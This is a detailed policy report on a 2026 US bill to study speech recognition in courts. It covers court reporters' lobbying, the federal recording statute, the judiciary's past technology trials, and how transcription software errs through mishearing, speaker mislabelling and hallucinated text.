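Much of the white paper's evidence concerns audio recording, not speech recognition. In one example, a family lawyer, Melissa Buchman, lost a domestic violence case because 55 pages of testimony were missing from the digital recording of a remote deposition. A human typist working from that recording could not have transcribed the missing testimony either. The white paper also objects to audio recording because typing up an hour of it takes the average person four hours. Software like Lawrence County's,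 which drafts the text for a reporter to correct, has weakened that argument.

The draft's 11 questions closely follow the white paper's subjects: accuracy, unusual speech patterns, costs, cybersecurity and the authenticity of stored records. The questions are reasonable, but they began as one side's concerns, which may be why none of them covers the shortage of court reporters or how often human reporters make mistakes. The 2026 bill does not cover either subject.

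### How the draft became the bill

| | 2025 draft | 2026 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Any AI used in the courts | Software that turns speech into text |
| Listed questions | 11 | 15 |
| Start | All members appointed within 180 days of enactment | Task force set up within 60 days of enactment; no deadline for appointments |
| Members | Up to 15, no more than a third of them federal | 15, of whom 4 are federal |
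| Ties to AI providers | No rule | Banned for outside members |
| Before the final report | Interim report with recommendations after one year, and "periodic updates" | Status reports every four months |
| Final report | 18 months after the task force is established | The same |

The biggest change from the draft is the narrower focus on speech recognition. The draft covered every use of AI in state and federal courts, including the analysis of documents in PACER, the federal courts' online records system. The task force would have had to study chatbots and draft rulings as well as transcripts, which would have been too much for 18 months.

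The narrowing also explains some odd wording in the bill's item on court spending, which covers only "managerial and administrative tasks". That phrase made sense in a study of all AI, which could have included scheduling software, but the drafters kept it after limiting the bill to speech recognition, where it fits badly.

The number of questions rose from 11 to 15, but only two of the additions, on disrupted hearings and the ten-year outlook, cover new subjects. The drafters also split the question about visible marks in two and added an item on recommendations, which the draft already required in another clause.

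Other changes made the questions less even-handed and less favourable to the software. The draft that NCRA's magazine posted would have had the task force examine whether AI compromises "or otherwise improves" the accuracy of records. The matching item in the bill, item 12, covers only harm. A question about the "potential benefits or issues" of using AI to analyse records became an item on "any other risks". Item 1 of the bill could still produce an answer favourable to the software.

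The draft also went further than the bill on version data, raising the possibility of logging all changes to a record to create an "immutable history". Such a log could have shown what a person corrected after the software had finished. The bill mentions only changes the software made. On vendors, the question in the draft was how much oversight they need, while the question in the bill is whether courts should have guidance on choosing them.

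The bill improved the draft's membership rules in one respect and worsened them in others. It added the civil liberties specialist and the judge, whereas the draft described the outside members only as experts in courtroom technology and record-making, or members of professional associations in that field. But the draft's federal seats were open to attorneys who specialise in court technology and record-making, not just prosecutors, so a federal public defender with that background could probably have served. The draft also let the outside members elect their own co-chair, while the bill has the director of NIJ choose one.

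The bill has no deadline for appointments, so the new timetable is not clearly faster. Congress would also wait longer for recommendations than the one year set in the draft.

### NCRA's campaign

Weeks before the bill was introduced, NCRA trained more than 70 members to lobby for it at a three-day "Leadership & Legislative Boot Camp", which included visits to lawmakers and their staff on Capitol Hill. According to The JCR, Dave Wenhold, the association's executive director, and Colin Brehm, its head of government relations, led the training. NCRA was also running a public campaign with the slogan "The Real AI: Accuracy & Integrity".

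The lobbying continued after March. Two Wisconsin court reporters, Michelle Gudex and Erica Schueler, approached Representative Glenn Grothman's office as constituents, and NCRA credits them with winning his support. The association encouraged its other members to help find co-sponsors from both parties. This is ordinary lobbying, and it suits a profession with members in many congressional districts.

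The bill provides for a study and reserves one task force seat for a member of a record-making association. NCRA's announcement made the bill sound stronger than it is, promising "comprehensive oversight mechanisms" and a task force of judicial officials and court reporting professionals. NCRA seems to expect its profession to have more influence than that seat alone would give it.

### What the supporters want

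In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Peter Welch, Wicker said that federal courts had begun using the technology to improve their processes and that accuracy was critical to fair justice. He did not name any courts. Hageman, a lawyer for more than three decades, said the justice system required "precision and security" and called for vigorous oversight. Welch cited "substantial privacy and civil liberty concerns". None of the three named a case in which speech recognition had damaged a court record.

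Welch also called court reporters and captioners "irreplaceable", which prejudges part of what the task force would study. His office was more open to the technology when it described a "hybrid model" to FedScoop. The two positions are compatible if court reporters review the machine's text. But the office's example, Los Angeles County, involved summaries of motions and draft rulings in civil cases, not transcripts. Only the 2025 draft would have covered those uses.

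Cindy Isaacsen, NCRA's president, told FedScoop that the bill was a way to "pump the brakes" before "we just shove it in every courtroom in America". She said court reporters would be open to AI if it proved better than they are. Hesitant courts would have a reason to wait while a study was in progress, and a delay would benefit reporters whatever the study found.

NCRA's formal position, set out in its *Policies and Procedures Manual*, is that AI can be a "supplemental tool" but "cannot replace" a trained, certified human in creating, preserving and certifying the official record. This is milder than the white paper's conclusion, and it would allow corrected drafts like those in Lawrence County if a court reporter remained responsible for them. But it would rule out machine-generated text as the official record no matter how accurate the software became.

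### Other interests

The sponsors' announcement lists no supporter except NCRA, and FedScoop's article quotes no software vendor, recording company, judge or civil liberties group. These groups' interests differ from NCRA's in ways that would matter to the study. Vendors and recording companies want to sell to courts. Civil liberties groups might worry about where a vendor stores sensitive testimony, but also about defendants and tenants who have no transcript.

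The California dispute shows how people who want a fair record can disagree with court reporters. Before the state Supreme Court's August 2026 order, two legal nonprofits asked the court to guarantee electronic recording for low-income civil litigants when no reporter was available. They said the shortage of reporters had created a "crisis", according to Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*. Without a recording, their clients often had no record at all. The bill reserves no seat on the task force for a representative of such litigants, though the civil liberties specialist might represent them.

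State courts are already studying AI transcription without waiting for Congress. *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks*, published by the Williamsburg Independent in October 2026, described AI-assisted transcription as a "promising tool" for making transcripts more available. Work of this kind could give the task force a starting point, or make part of its report redundant.

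### Protecting a profession or using its knowledge

There is a good case that the bill protects court reporters. Their association promoted it, the bill's questions largely follow their white paper, and its final wording leaves out some of the software's possible benefits. The bill bars outside members of the task force from having ties to AI providers but not to court reporting. The NCRA manual says that reporters rely on sales of transcript copies for part of their income. It also says that leadership roles in the profession and financial ties to vendors could create conflicts of interest that people should disclose.

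The best reply is that court reporters know how a record goes wrong. The NCRA white paper lists the minimum a court needs to rely on recordings: signs telling people they are being recorded, reminders to speak slowly and clearly, well-placed microphones, and someone to monitor the audio. A company testing its software on clean recordings could easily overlook these needs.

But court reporters can know how software fails without knowing how often it fails. A reporter who corrects machine drafts sees many of the software's errors but will not notice all of their own. The reporter who wrote "where Bob", for example, did not notice the mistake. Only a test that scores reporters and software against the same audio can show which makes more errors. Court reporters could help design the test and choose difficult hearings for it, but they should not control it alone.

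The charge of protectionism is therefore strongest against the membership rules and the one-sided wording, and much weaker against the study itself. Courts are already buying the software, and litigants would benefit from an independent study of it even if court reporters were the first to ask for one. The sponsors could answer most of the charge by restoring the words "or otherwise improves" and requiring a comparison with human reporters.

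### Status in December 2026

Neither version of the bill has left committee. The Senate referred S. 4154 to its Judiciary Committee on 19 March 2026, and no later action is recorded. The House counterpart, H.R. 7997, was still before the House Judiciary Committee in November and had not come to a vote.

The House bill has four known co-sponsors:

| Co-sponsor | Party and place | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
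| Pete Stauber | Republican, Minnesota | 19 March 2026 |
| Eleanor Holmes Norton | Democrat, District of Columbia | 27 March 2026 |
| Derek Schmidt | Republican, Kansas | 16 April 2026 |
| Glenn Grothman | Republican, Wisconsin | Reported 1 June 2026 |

Norton, the only Democrat among them, cannot vote on the bill's final passage in the House because she is the delegate for the District of Columbia. Hageman and Grothman sit on the House Judiciary Committee and Welch on the Senate Judiciary Committee, so the bill has had supporters on both committees where it is stuck.

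Bills like this often stall. Congress Docket's *Judiciary*, an unofficial tracker, counts 763 bills referred to the Senate committee, and 434 of them had seen no action for at least 60 days. But bills on courtroom technology can advance. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that two bipartisan bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in June 2026, although the Judicial Conference opposed them and warned of deepfakes.

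The bill will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, in about four weeks. No hearing is on record, so its best chance would be for the sponsors to attach it to a larger bill, and there is no sign that they have. Supporters in the next Congress could reintroduce the text, but it would get new numbers and go back to the committees, and co-sponsors would all have to sign up again.

The House version of the bill will need a new lead sponsor because Hageman is moving to the Senate. Grothman would be an obvious candidate if he keeps his seat on the Judiciary Committee. Hageman won Wyoming's Senate seat on 3 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Republican Harriet Hageman wins election to U.S. Senate from Wyoming*, 2026) and will succeed Cynthia Lummis, who is retiring. Wicker's term runs until January 2031 and Welch's until January 2029, so all three original sponsors can work on the bill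 in the Senate.

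## How federal courts make the record and decide on new technology

The bill is still in committee, but the federal courts could probably allow machine-made records without it. In 1982 Congress gave the Judicial Conference broad power to approve new recording methods. The Conference has since approved tape recording and digital audio, each after a study by the judiciary's researchers. The Conference has no such power over state courts.

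### What the statute allows

Federal trial courts had no official reporters until 1944. Judges prepared transcripts themselves or the parties hired private stenographers, according to *Court Officers and Staff*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and education agency. A 1944 law created the position and required reporters to work "by shorthand or by mechanical means". Congress added sound recording to the permitted methods in 1965, and in 1982 it dropped the rule that an official reporter must attend every session.

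Section 753(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* now requires a court to record its sessions verbatim by shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording "or any other method". The Conference must list the permitted means in its regulations, and the judge must approve the one used. The court must record all criminal proceedings held in open court. In other cases, the parties can agree to do without a record if the judge consents.

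"Any other method" is broad enough to cover speech recognition, so the Conference could probably allow it by regulation, without new legislation. A court would more likely read "verbatim" as ruling out summaries than as requiring a perfect record, since court reporters make mistakes too. An opponent could still argue that software that drops or invents words does not meet that standard.

The Conference could not take people out of the process, however, because only Congress could change the statute that requires them. A "reporter or other individual" must certify the original record, such as shorthand notes or audio, which the clerk keeps for at least ten years. The same person must certify any transcript made from it. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. Each district court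 must also appoint at least one court reporter.

The statute is much less clear about what the person must do before signing, and it does not mention checking a transcript against audio. According to the U.S. Courts policy guide, operators in some courts certify a sound recording just by logging in with a personal ID and password to upload the file. That is reasonable for audio, because the operator is only vouching that the file is the recording of the hearing. If the Conference also accepted a login for machine-generated text, someone could certify a day of testimony that nobody had read. A sensible regulation would require the court to keep the audio and the certifier to compare the text with it.

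In criminal cases, someone must transcribe and certify every arraignment, plea and sentencing unless the court has a certified sound recording of it. This exception covers only sound recordings, so live machine text would not qualify.

A simpler approach would be to keep the audio as the original record and use software only to draft the transcript, as Lawrence County, Ohio, does. The federal statute regulates who certifies a transcript but not how that person produces it, so it would not prevent this.

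### The approved methods

The guide's chapter on recording methods, last revised in November 2023, describes four:

| Method | Who captures the words | How they become text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pen shorthand | A reporter writes in symbols | The reporter transcribes the notes |
| Stenotype | A reporter types phonetic shorthand | Software translates the keystrokes during the hearing, or the reporter or an assistant does it later |
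| Voice writing | A reporter repeats every word into a mask microphone | Speech recognition software may transcribe the reporter's voice |
| Electronic sound recording | An operator records several channels of audio and keeps a log | A transcription service produces a transcript if someone orders one |

Voice writing already uses speech recognition to make the federal record, but under unusually easy conditions. The software processes the speech of one trained speaker, close to the microphone, using a personal voice dictionary. The reporter has already sorted out who said what and can correct the text before certifying it. A low error rate for voice writers would therefore be weak evidence of how accurately the same software would transcribe a mumbling witness and two lawyers interrupting each other.

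Sound recording still depends on people. The operator keeps a log that helps the transcriber follow the hearing, and on approved digital systems the operator can listen to what the machine has stored and notice if a channel is dead. The clerk later sends the audio and the log to the transcription service. The clerk's listed duties include checking that the finished transcript follows the Conference's format, but not checking its words against the audio.

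A court may not run its sound recording equipment as a backup while a reporter takes the record, because there can be "only one official original record". This rule avoids disputes over which version counts, but it also leaves many federal hearings without official audio that could be used to check the accuracy of the reporter or of speech recognition software.

Each district judge chooses how to make the record, so approval by the Conference would allow machine text without requiring it. The choice also affects jobs, because when a judge switches from a reporter to sound recording, funding for the reporter's position ends after 90 days, with one possible extension of up to 120 days.

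The guide applies to the federal district courts, including those in Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the Virgin Islands, and to the bankruptcy courts. It does not apply to the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, the Court of International Trade or the Court of Federal Claims, all of which fall within the bill's definition of the US judicial system.

Bankruptcy courts have no official reporters, so a bankruptcy judge who wants one must use a contractor. In 1994 the Conference rejected live text from reporters in these courts because it did not seem worth the cost, though judges with disabilities can get an exception. By 1999 the Conference was encouraging bankruptcy judges and magistrate judges (who handle many preliminary hearings in the district courts) to use sound recording, and the guide still makes recording the general rule for magistrate judges. If the federal courts adopt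 automatic transcription, it may well start in these courtrooms, because they already have the audio.

### Whether federal courts already use automatic transcription

Wicker did not say which federal courts "have begun using this technology to improve their processes". If he meant software that transcribes hearings by itself, there appears to be no public evidence that any federal court uses it. The U.S. Courts page on court reporting lists only the four established methods, and press coverage of the bill named no federal court using any other.

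He may have meant AI in general. The preceding sentence in his statement, as MeriTalk printed it, is about the expanding capabilities of artificial intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) reported that federal judges, clerks and other staff were trying AI for routine administrative tasks, which fits the phrase "improve their processes" well. Voice writers' software would also make the statement true, though it is not new.

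Private transcription services may also be drafting federal transcripts with speech recognition and correcting them before certifying them, and a judge might never know. The task force could ask the services how much federal testimony already passes through such software, which would cost less than most of its other work.

### The 1999 trial of digital audio

The best guide to how the Conference might handle speech recognition is how it handled the move from cassette tape to computers. In the late 1990s several courts wanted digital recording, but the regulations allowed only analogue tape. In September 1997 the Conference authorised a trial in six district courts and six bankruptcy courts. Stienstra, Lombard and colleagues evaluated the trial for the Federal Judicial Center in *Digital Audio Recording Technology* (1999).

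Eleven of the courts used one of three commercial systems. The bankruptcy court for eastern Washington built its own from off-the-shelf parts for about $8,800 a unit, initially to record telephone conferences. The trial covered 18 courtrooms, most of which had the equipment for less than a year. The courts had to keep their tape recorders running as a backup. The researchers relied mainly on interviews with judges, court staff, vendors and transcribers.

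Two of the three commercial systems mostly worked well in seven of the eight courts that had them. The third still had technical problems when the study ended, and staff could not type log notes quickly enough during fast hearings. One court gave up after its vendor failed to deliver promised changes. One vendor changed the software by modem without telling the court, which interrupted the recording of a hearing. Judges and lawyers usually didn't notice when a system failed, because staff went back to handwritten notes and the tape was still running.

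Digital recording also cost roughly $27,500 per courtroom, against $6,000 for tape, although the researchers called their estimate "very imprecise". Yet all the pilot courts, including the one that had given up, recommended approval. They liked the quicker playback and wanted recordings that could link to their other computer systems. They also worried about how long tape equipment would remain available, since only two companies still made approved machines.

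Stienstra and colleagues concluded that there was too little experience with digital recording to judge its effect on transcription, and they did not compare the quality of digital and tape records. Three courts, all with the same vendor's system, accounted for more than 100 transcripts, and their transcribers said the audio was mostly very good. In several other courts, the transcription firms would not buy the necessary equipment or software. One transcriber said the software cost more than she billed in a year for work from that courtroom.

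The Conference nevertheless approved digital audio in September 1999. Its minutes (Judicial Conference, 1999) cite the study as finding that the technology could provide "a reliable, accurate record" and a basis for accurate, timely transcripts. This was more than the study had established, because nobody had measured accuracy. As conditions of the approval, the Administrative Office first had to write guidelines with technical requirements and a self-assessment tool for courts, and courts would get no more money than tape systems cost.

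The missing measurement probably did little harm with audio recording, because a recording preserves the witness's voice and a transcriber who is unsure of a word can replay it. Speech recognition replaces the voice with text. Interviews like those of 1999 would be a poor way to evaluate speech recognition, because a judge who is happy with a fluent transcript may not have noticed its mistakes.

The backup is still worth copying. If a court ran the software alongside its usual method, a software failure would not damage the record, and researchers could compare the software's text with the certified transcript and the audio. In courtrooms with a reporter, the Conference would probably have to relax its ban on backup recording during the test.

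An earlier study is closer to what speech recognition needs. When Congress changed the statute in 1982 to allow other methods, it ordered the Conference to experiment with them for a year. *A Comparative Evaluation of Stenographic and Audiotape Methods* (Greenwood, 1983), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, compared the established method with the proposed one, and the Conference then authorised tape recording from January 1984. Congress could do the same for speech recognition by ordering the Conference to compare it with the existing methods before approving it. The test would cover only the federal courts, but the Conference would have the power to act on the results.

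### How the judiciary governs AI now

The federal judiciary already has an AI task force. Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, set it up in 2025 and described it that October in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its members are judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff from all types of federal court, according to the Administrative Office (2025). Their job is to identify the issues AI raises for the judiciary and recommend policies.

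On 31 July 2025 the courts received the task force's interim guidance, a set of "general, non-technical suggestions". It cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. Judges and staff remain accountable for work they do with AI's help. The guidance also suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and that courts consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

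FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that a judiciary spokesperson declined to give the outlet a copy of the guidance, so the public knows it mainly from Conrad's letter. The letter does not mention speech recognition or transcripts. For a transcript, following the advice to verify AI output would mean listening to the whole hearing, but a recommendation is weaker than a regulation under § 753.

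Conrad was writing because of two faulty court orders. In one, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued the other in a separate case. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges said their staff had used generative AI. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

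Both judges withdrew the orders after litigants pointed out the errors. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, along with printed copies of all the cases it cites. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders and has added layers of review.

Both episodes show how easily a judge's chambers can issue an unchecked draft, though neither involved speech recognition. The litigants could catch the errors by looking up the law and the case papers, but a lawyer who suspects an error in a transcript needs the audio or someone's notes.

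The judiciary has also tried to write formal rules on AI, with little success so far. In August 2025 it published a proposed evidence rule, Rule 707, on machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness. A committee was separately considering whether deepfakes required changes to the rules on authenticating evidence. By November 2026 the wider effort faced concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the effort.

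The stalled rules concern what parties may put before a court, so they would not prevent the Conference from changing how courts make the record. Amendments to the evidence rules go through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress. The Conference can approve a recording method by regulation alone, and it approved digital audio three months after its committee recommended it. This process is convenient for courts, but it gives defendants, court reporters and vendors less opportunity to object.

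### Whether the two task forces would overlap

In the federal courts, the task force's recommendations would overlap considerably with the interim guidance, which already covers buying AI tools, security and disclosure, all topics on the bill's list. A second set of recommendations, from a group appointed by the Justice Department, could confuse courts that already have one from their own administrators.

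Measuring how well speech recognition software works would be new. In his letter, Conrad describes no test of it and no plan for one. Unlike the task force in the bill, his covers all uses of AI and, as he described it, includes only judges and court staff.

The existing group could handle federal policy while the new one tests software on audio from state and federal courts. Confidentiality would be an obstacle, because judges will not want to send sealed testimony to a vendor. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Daniel Ho and Martin (2026) propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing advanced AI models. If it also accepted speech recognition software, researchers could score vendors' products there without the audio leaving the courts' control.

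## How speech recognition produces a transcript and where it errs

Speech recognition software usually works as a chain of programs, each processing the output of the one before. If the microphone misses a word, the programs can only predict what it was. Anyone testing a product for courts would want to know where in the chain its errors arise, because a court can prevent some errors with a better microphone but needs a person to correct others.

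### From the microphone to the first text

A microphone converts sound into an electrical signal, which a converter measures thousands of times a second. Distance from the microphone causes much of the trouble in a courtroom. When a witness leans back, their voice becomes fainter relative to the ventilation noise and the echo, and turning up the volume amplifies everything equally. Overlapping speech is just as hard to handle, because when a lawyer and a witness talk into the same microphone at once, their voices merge into one signal that no program can fully separate.

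Federal courts with electronic sound recording record on several channels, which helps if each person has a microphone. But a loud lawyer's voice also reaches the witness's microphone, and the software may then transcribe the same words twice. Microphones can't capture a nod, but a court reporter who sees one can ask for a spoken answer.

Filtering out noise can make a transcript less accurate. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports that a neural network for enhancing speech consistently increased transcription errors in tests on police body-camera audio. In the end, the researchers only evened out the loudness before transcription.

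Many systems then run a speech detector, which discards stretches that seem to contain no speech. It can also discard whispering, which is a problem for bench conferences, where lawyers talk quietly to the judge so that the jury cannot hear. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on scripted English dictations by one speaker. On normal speech in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%. Another model, Qwen3-ASR, had a rate of 32% on whispered speech, which the researchers attributed to the speech detector in their own set-up. Relaxing the detector cut the rate to 6%. In another test, with 107 speakers, four systems lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others lost under 2%. A court that compared products only on ordinary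 speech would miss these differences.

The software next cuts the sound into overlapping slices, each about a fortieth of a second long. For each slice, it calculates the energy in each of several dozen frequency bands. The result is a grid of numbers, which engineers call features. This step is reliable, but it cannot restore frequencies missing from the audio. The sounds "s" and "f", for example, differ mainly at high frequencies that an ordinary telephone line removes, so a witness who testifies by phone is harder to transcribe.

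A neural network turns the features into text. In Whisper, a widely used model that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download, one half of the network condenses up to 30 seconds of features into a numerical summary. The other half produces the text in pieces, each a word or part of one. At every step, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece, based on the sound and the text so far. The text so far lets the network choose correctly between "their" and "there", which sound the same.

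It also tends to replace rare words with common ones, which leads to mistakes in names. *Whisper* (2026), a study of the model on basketball commentary, classified 35% of the model's errors as names replaced by similar-sounding words. For example, the player "Kristaps Porzingis" became "Christmas Por Zingas". Specialist terms accounted for another 28% of errors. Court hearings also contain many names and specialist terms.

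Developers can reduce such errors by making expected words more probable. *CourtNav* (2026) describes a system for navigating court documents by voice that uses a list of statutes, party names and legal terms. In *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings*, Saadany and Orăsan (2022) adapted a general system to British legal language, which lowered its word error rate and avoided some critical errors in legal terms. But specialisation can introduce new mistakes. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) reports that a version tuned to regional British speech transcribed "courtney" as "court name", while the original model did not. A list of names has a similar risk. If a case involved someone called Bob, adding his name to the list would make the system more likely to transcribe "whereupon" as "where Bob".

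### Speaker labels, punctuation and clean-up

The text does not yet show who said what. Speaker labelling programs typically divide the recording into stretches with one voice each, calculate a numerical profile of the voice in each stretch, and group stretches with similar profiles. They label the groups "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on, and someone must then match the labels to people. Attributing words to the wrong person can be as serious as getting a word wrong, because a lawyer's suggestion may appear as the witness's testimony.

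Hearings often involve more people than speaker-labelling programs can handle. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (2026) tested speaker labelling on four Indian Supreme Court hearings with 5 to 23 speakers. One program found four speakers in every hearing. Its diarisation error rate, roughly the share of speaking time that a program misses, invents or gives to the wrong person, was 51.9%. Adding a step that linked voices across the hearing cut the rate to 24.9% and found 20 of the 23 speakers in the largest hearing. But in the hearing with five speakers, it raised the rate from 25.3% to 30.0%.

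Overlapping speech causes errors at this stage too. *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026) found that Whisper's word timings are inaccurate where people talk over each other. A program that uses those timings to match words to voices can assign a correctly recognised word to the wrong person.

The software also predicts punctuation, with some help from pauses. "No more payments came" and "No. More payments came" contain the same words but mean opposite things. The software has to choose one, and a reader of the transcript would not know there was a choice.

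As a final step, some products pass the text to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to make it more readable. In *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, the language model correctly changed "P NINETY NINE" to "P99", a technical term. In the same text, however, it deleted short words such as "was" and reduced the garbled name "DEVONSONCIS" to "DEVON", without marking either change. The draft was very poor, with a word error rate of about 56%, so the model would probably have done less damage to a better one. By tidying the garbled name, the model also removed a sign that a corrector should check the audio.

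Transcripts of testimony should also be verbatim rather than edited for readability. *Technological Requirements for Videoconferencing Judicial Hearings* (2025) distinguishes edited transcripts from verbatim ones, which keep the hesitations, repetitions and interruptions that help people judge a witness's credibility. Whisper often omits hesitations even without a clean-up step. In tests reported in *Prompting Whisper*, it captured 7% of the most common filler words, such as "uh" and "oh", before retraining and 63% after. Some sounds of this kind are answers, such as "uh-huh" for yes and "uh-uh" for no.

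### Correction by a person

In the last stage, a person corrects the draft against the audio. To save time, the corrector could check only the words with low confidence scores, which are the software's estimates of how likely each word is to be right. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found that such scores missed about half the errors. Listening to the whole recording, as Tina Riedel does in Lawrence County, takes longer but gives the corrector a chance to catch errors in words that the software scored highly.

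Other public services check less consistently. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a report on transcription tools in social work, in February 2026. It drew on 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, says in an article of the same title as the report that some social workers spent a few minutes checking each output and others spent hours. The social workers had caught "gibberish" around names and false reports of suicidal ideation.

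The report did not measure how often this happened. Some of the social workers also used the tools to write summaries, so the false reports may have come from the summaries rather than the transcription. Most of the social workers were enthusiastic about the time the tools saved, and Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, might do as well as an overworked social worker's own notes. Still, someone noticed these errors, and a social worker who checks for a few minutes will notice fewer.

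Speech recognition has made similar errors in medicine. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses. Such documents can also reach a court as evidence. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription posed "significant risks" for family cases. The bill would not cover social workers' notes, even those a judge relies on, because they are not court records.

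### How word error rate works

Researchers calculate a word error rate against a reference transcript, which they treat as correct. They call wrong words substitutions, missing words deletions and added words insertions:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a witness says, "I did not sign the second contract." That is seven words. Two programs each make one mistake:

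| Transcript | Error | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I did sign the second contract | "not" deleted | 1/7, about 14% |
| I did not sign that second contract | "that" for "the" | 1/7, about 14% |

The first transcript reverses the testimony, while the second hardly changes it. The formula gives them the same score because it counts every error equally.

The rate can also exceed 100%. If a witness answers "No" and the software produces "I don't know", the transcript has one wrong word and two added ones, for a rate of 300%. In a long hearing, that answer would barely change the overall rate.

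Even a low error rate can leave many errors in a transcript. A page has roughly 250 words, so a rate of 5% means about 12 errors per page, or about 2,500 in a 200-page day of testimony. Many would be harmless, but someone would have to check the whole transcript against the audio to find the others.

Researchers also tidy both texts before comparing them, which affects the score. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for policing, removed punctuation and capital letters, standardised spellings and numbers, and excluded passages that the human transcriber had found unintelligible. These choices are reasonable for comparing programs, but for a court they would hide the difference between the two readings of "No more payments came", as well as whatever the software had written for the excluded passages. A score can also understate a program's accuracy. *Adapting Whisper for Regional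 Dialects* found that much of the original model's apparent disadvantage reflected differences in transcription style, not misrecognised words.

One remedy is to weight errors by their effect on meaning. The NER model, a scoring method for live captions, does this. Britain's communications regulator regards a score of 98% as acceptable for live television subtitles, according to the University of Melbourne. But people have to judge the errors, which can take 10 to 15 times the length of the programme.

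It would take less work to calculate a separate error rate for the words that matter most. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) did this for sums of money, because an error in one could cost a negotiator money. The task force could do the same for negatives, names, numbers and dates, and report speaker errors separately.

### Why software invents text

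A hallucination is text that matches nothing anyone said. It differs from a mishearing, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", which has some basis in the sound.

Models like Whisper can invent text because they produce it piece by piece. When the sound is faint or absent, the model relies on what usually comes next in its training data. A wrong phrase then influences the next one, so an invention can grow into a fluent sentence. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio and transcripts from the internet, and some of the transcripts did not match their audio. This would explain why its inventions on audio without speech often resemble subtitles or applause markers, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes.

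In the best-known study of the problem, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short speech recordings through Whisper, some of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and roughly 38% of these inventions included something harmful or misleading. Fortune (2024) reported one example in which a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they "were Black". OpenAI itself advised against using the model in "decision-making contexts".

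If the 1% rate held in court, a hearing divided into 1,000 such recordings would have invented text in about ten of them. This would barely change the word error rate, since ten invented words in a 10,000-word hearing add only 0.1 percentage points. Longer pauses made invented text more likely, and witnesses pause when upset or reading an exhibit.

Newer systems still invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on recordings that contained only noise, for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to recognise uncertain signals, did so for 4.5%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a later version of Whisper, large-v3. This reduced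 how often it invented text for non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

These percentages are not comparable with the 1% from 2024, because these recordings contained no speech. They also depend heavily on the choice of sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* cites another team's test of the same large-v3 model on different clips, which found a rate of 40.3%. The tests show that the problem persists in later versions of Whisper, but they do not show how often a current product would invent testimony in a real hearing.

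A court could prevent many hallucinations by using a strict speech detector, which removes silence before the audio reaches the network. But a stricter detector is also more likely to delete quiet speech, such as a whispered bench conference. Any setting carries some of both risks, so a vendor that reports a low hallucination rate should also report how much quiet speech its product loses.

Invented text is also hard to detect afterwards. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) found in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* that checks on the text became less effective without a reference transcript, which a court would not have for a new hearing. Checks on the model's internal activity worked better, but a court could run them only if the vendor gave it access to the model.

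### Accuracy on court and comparable audio

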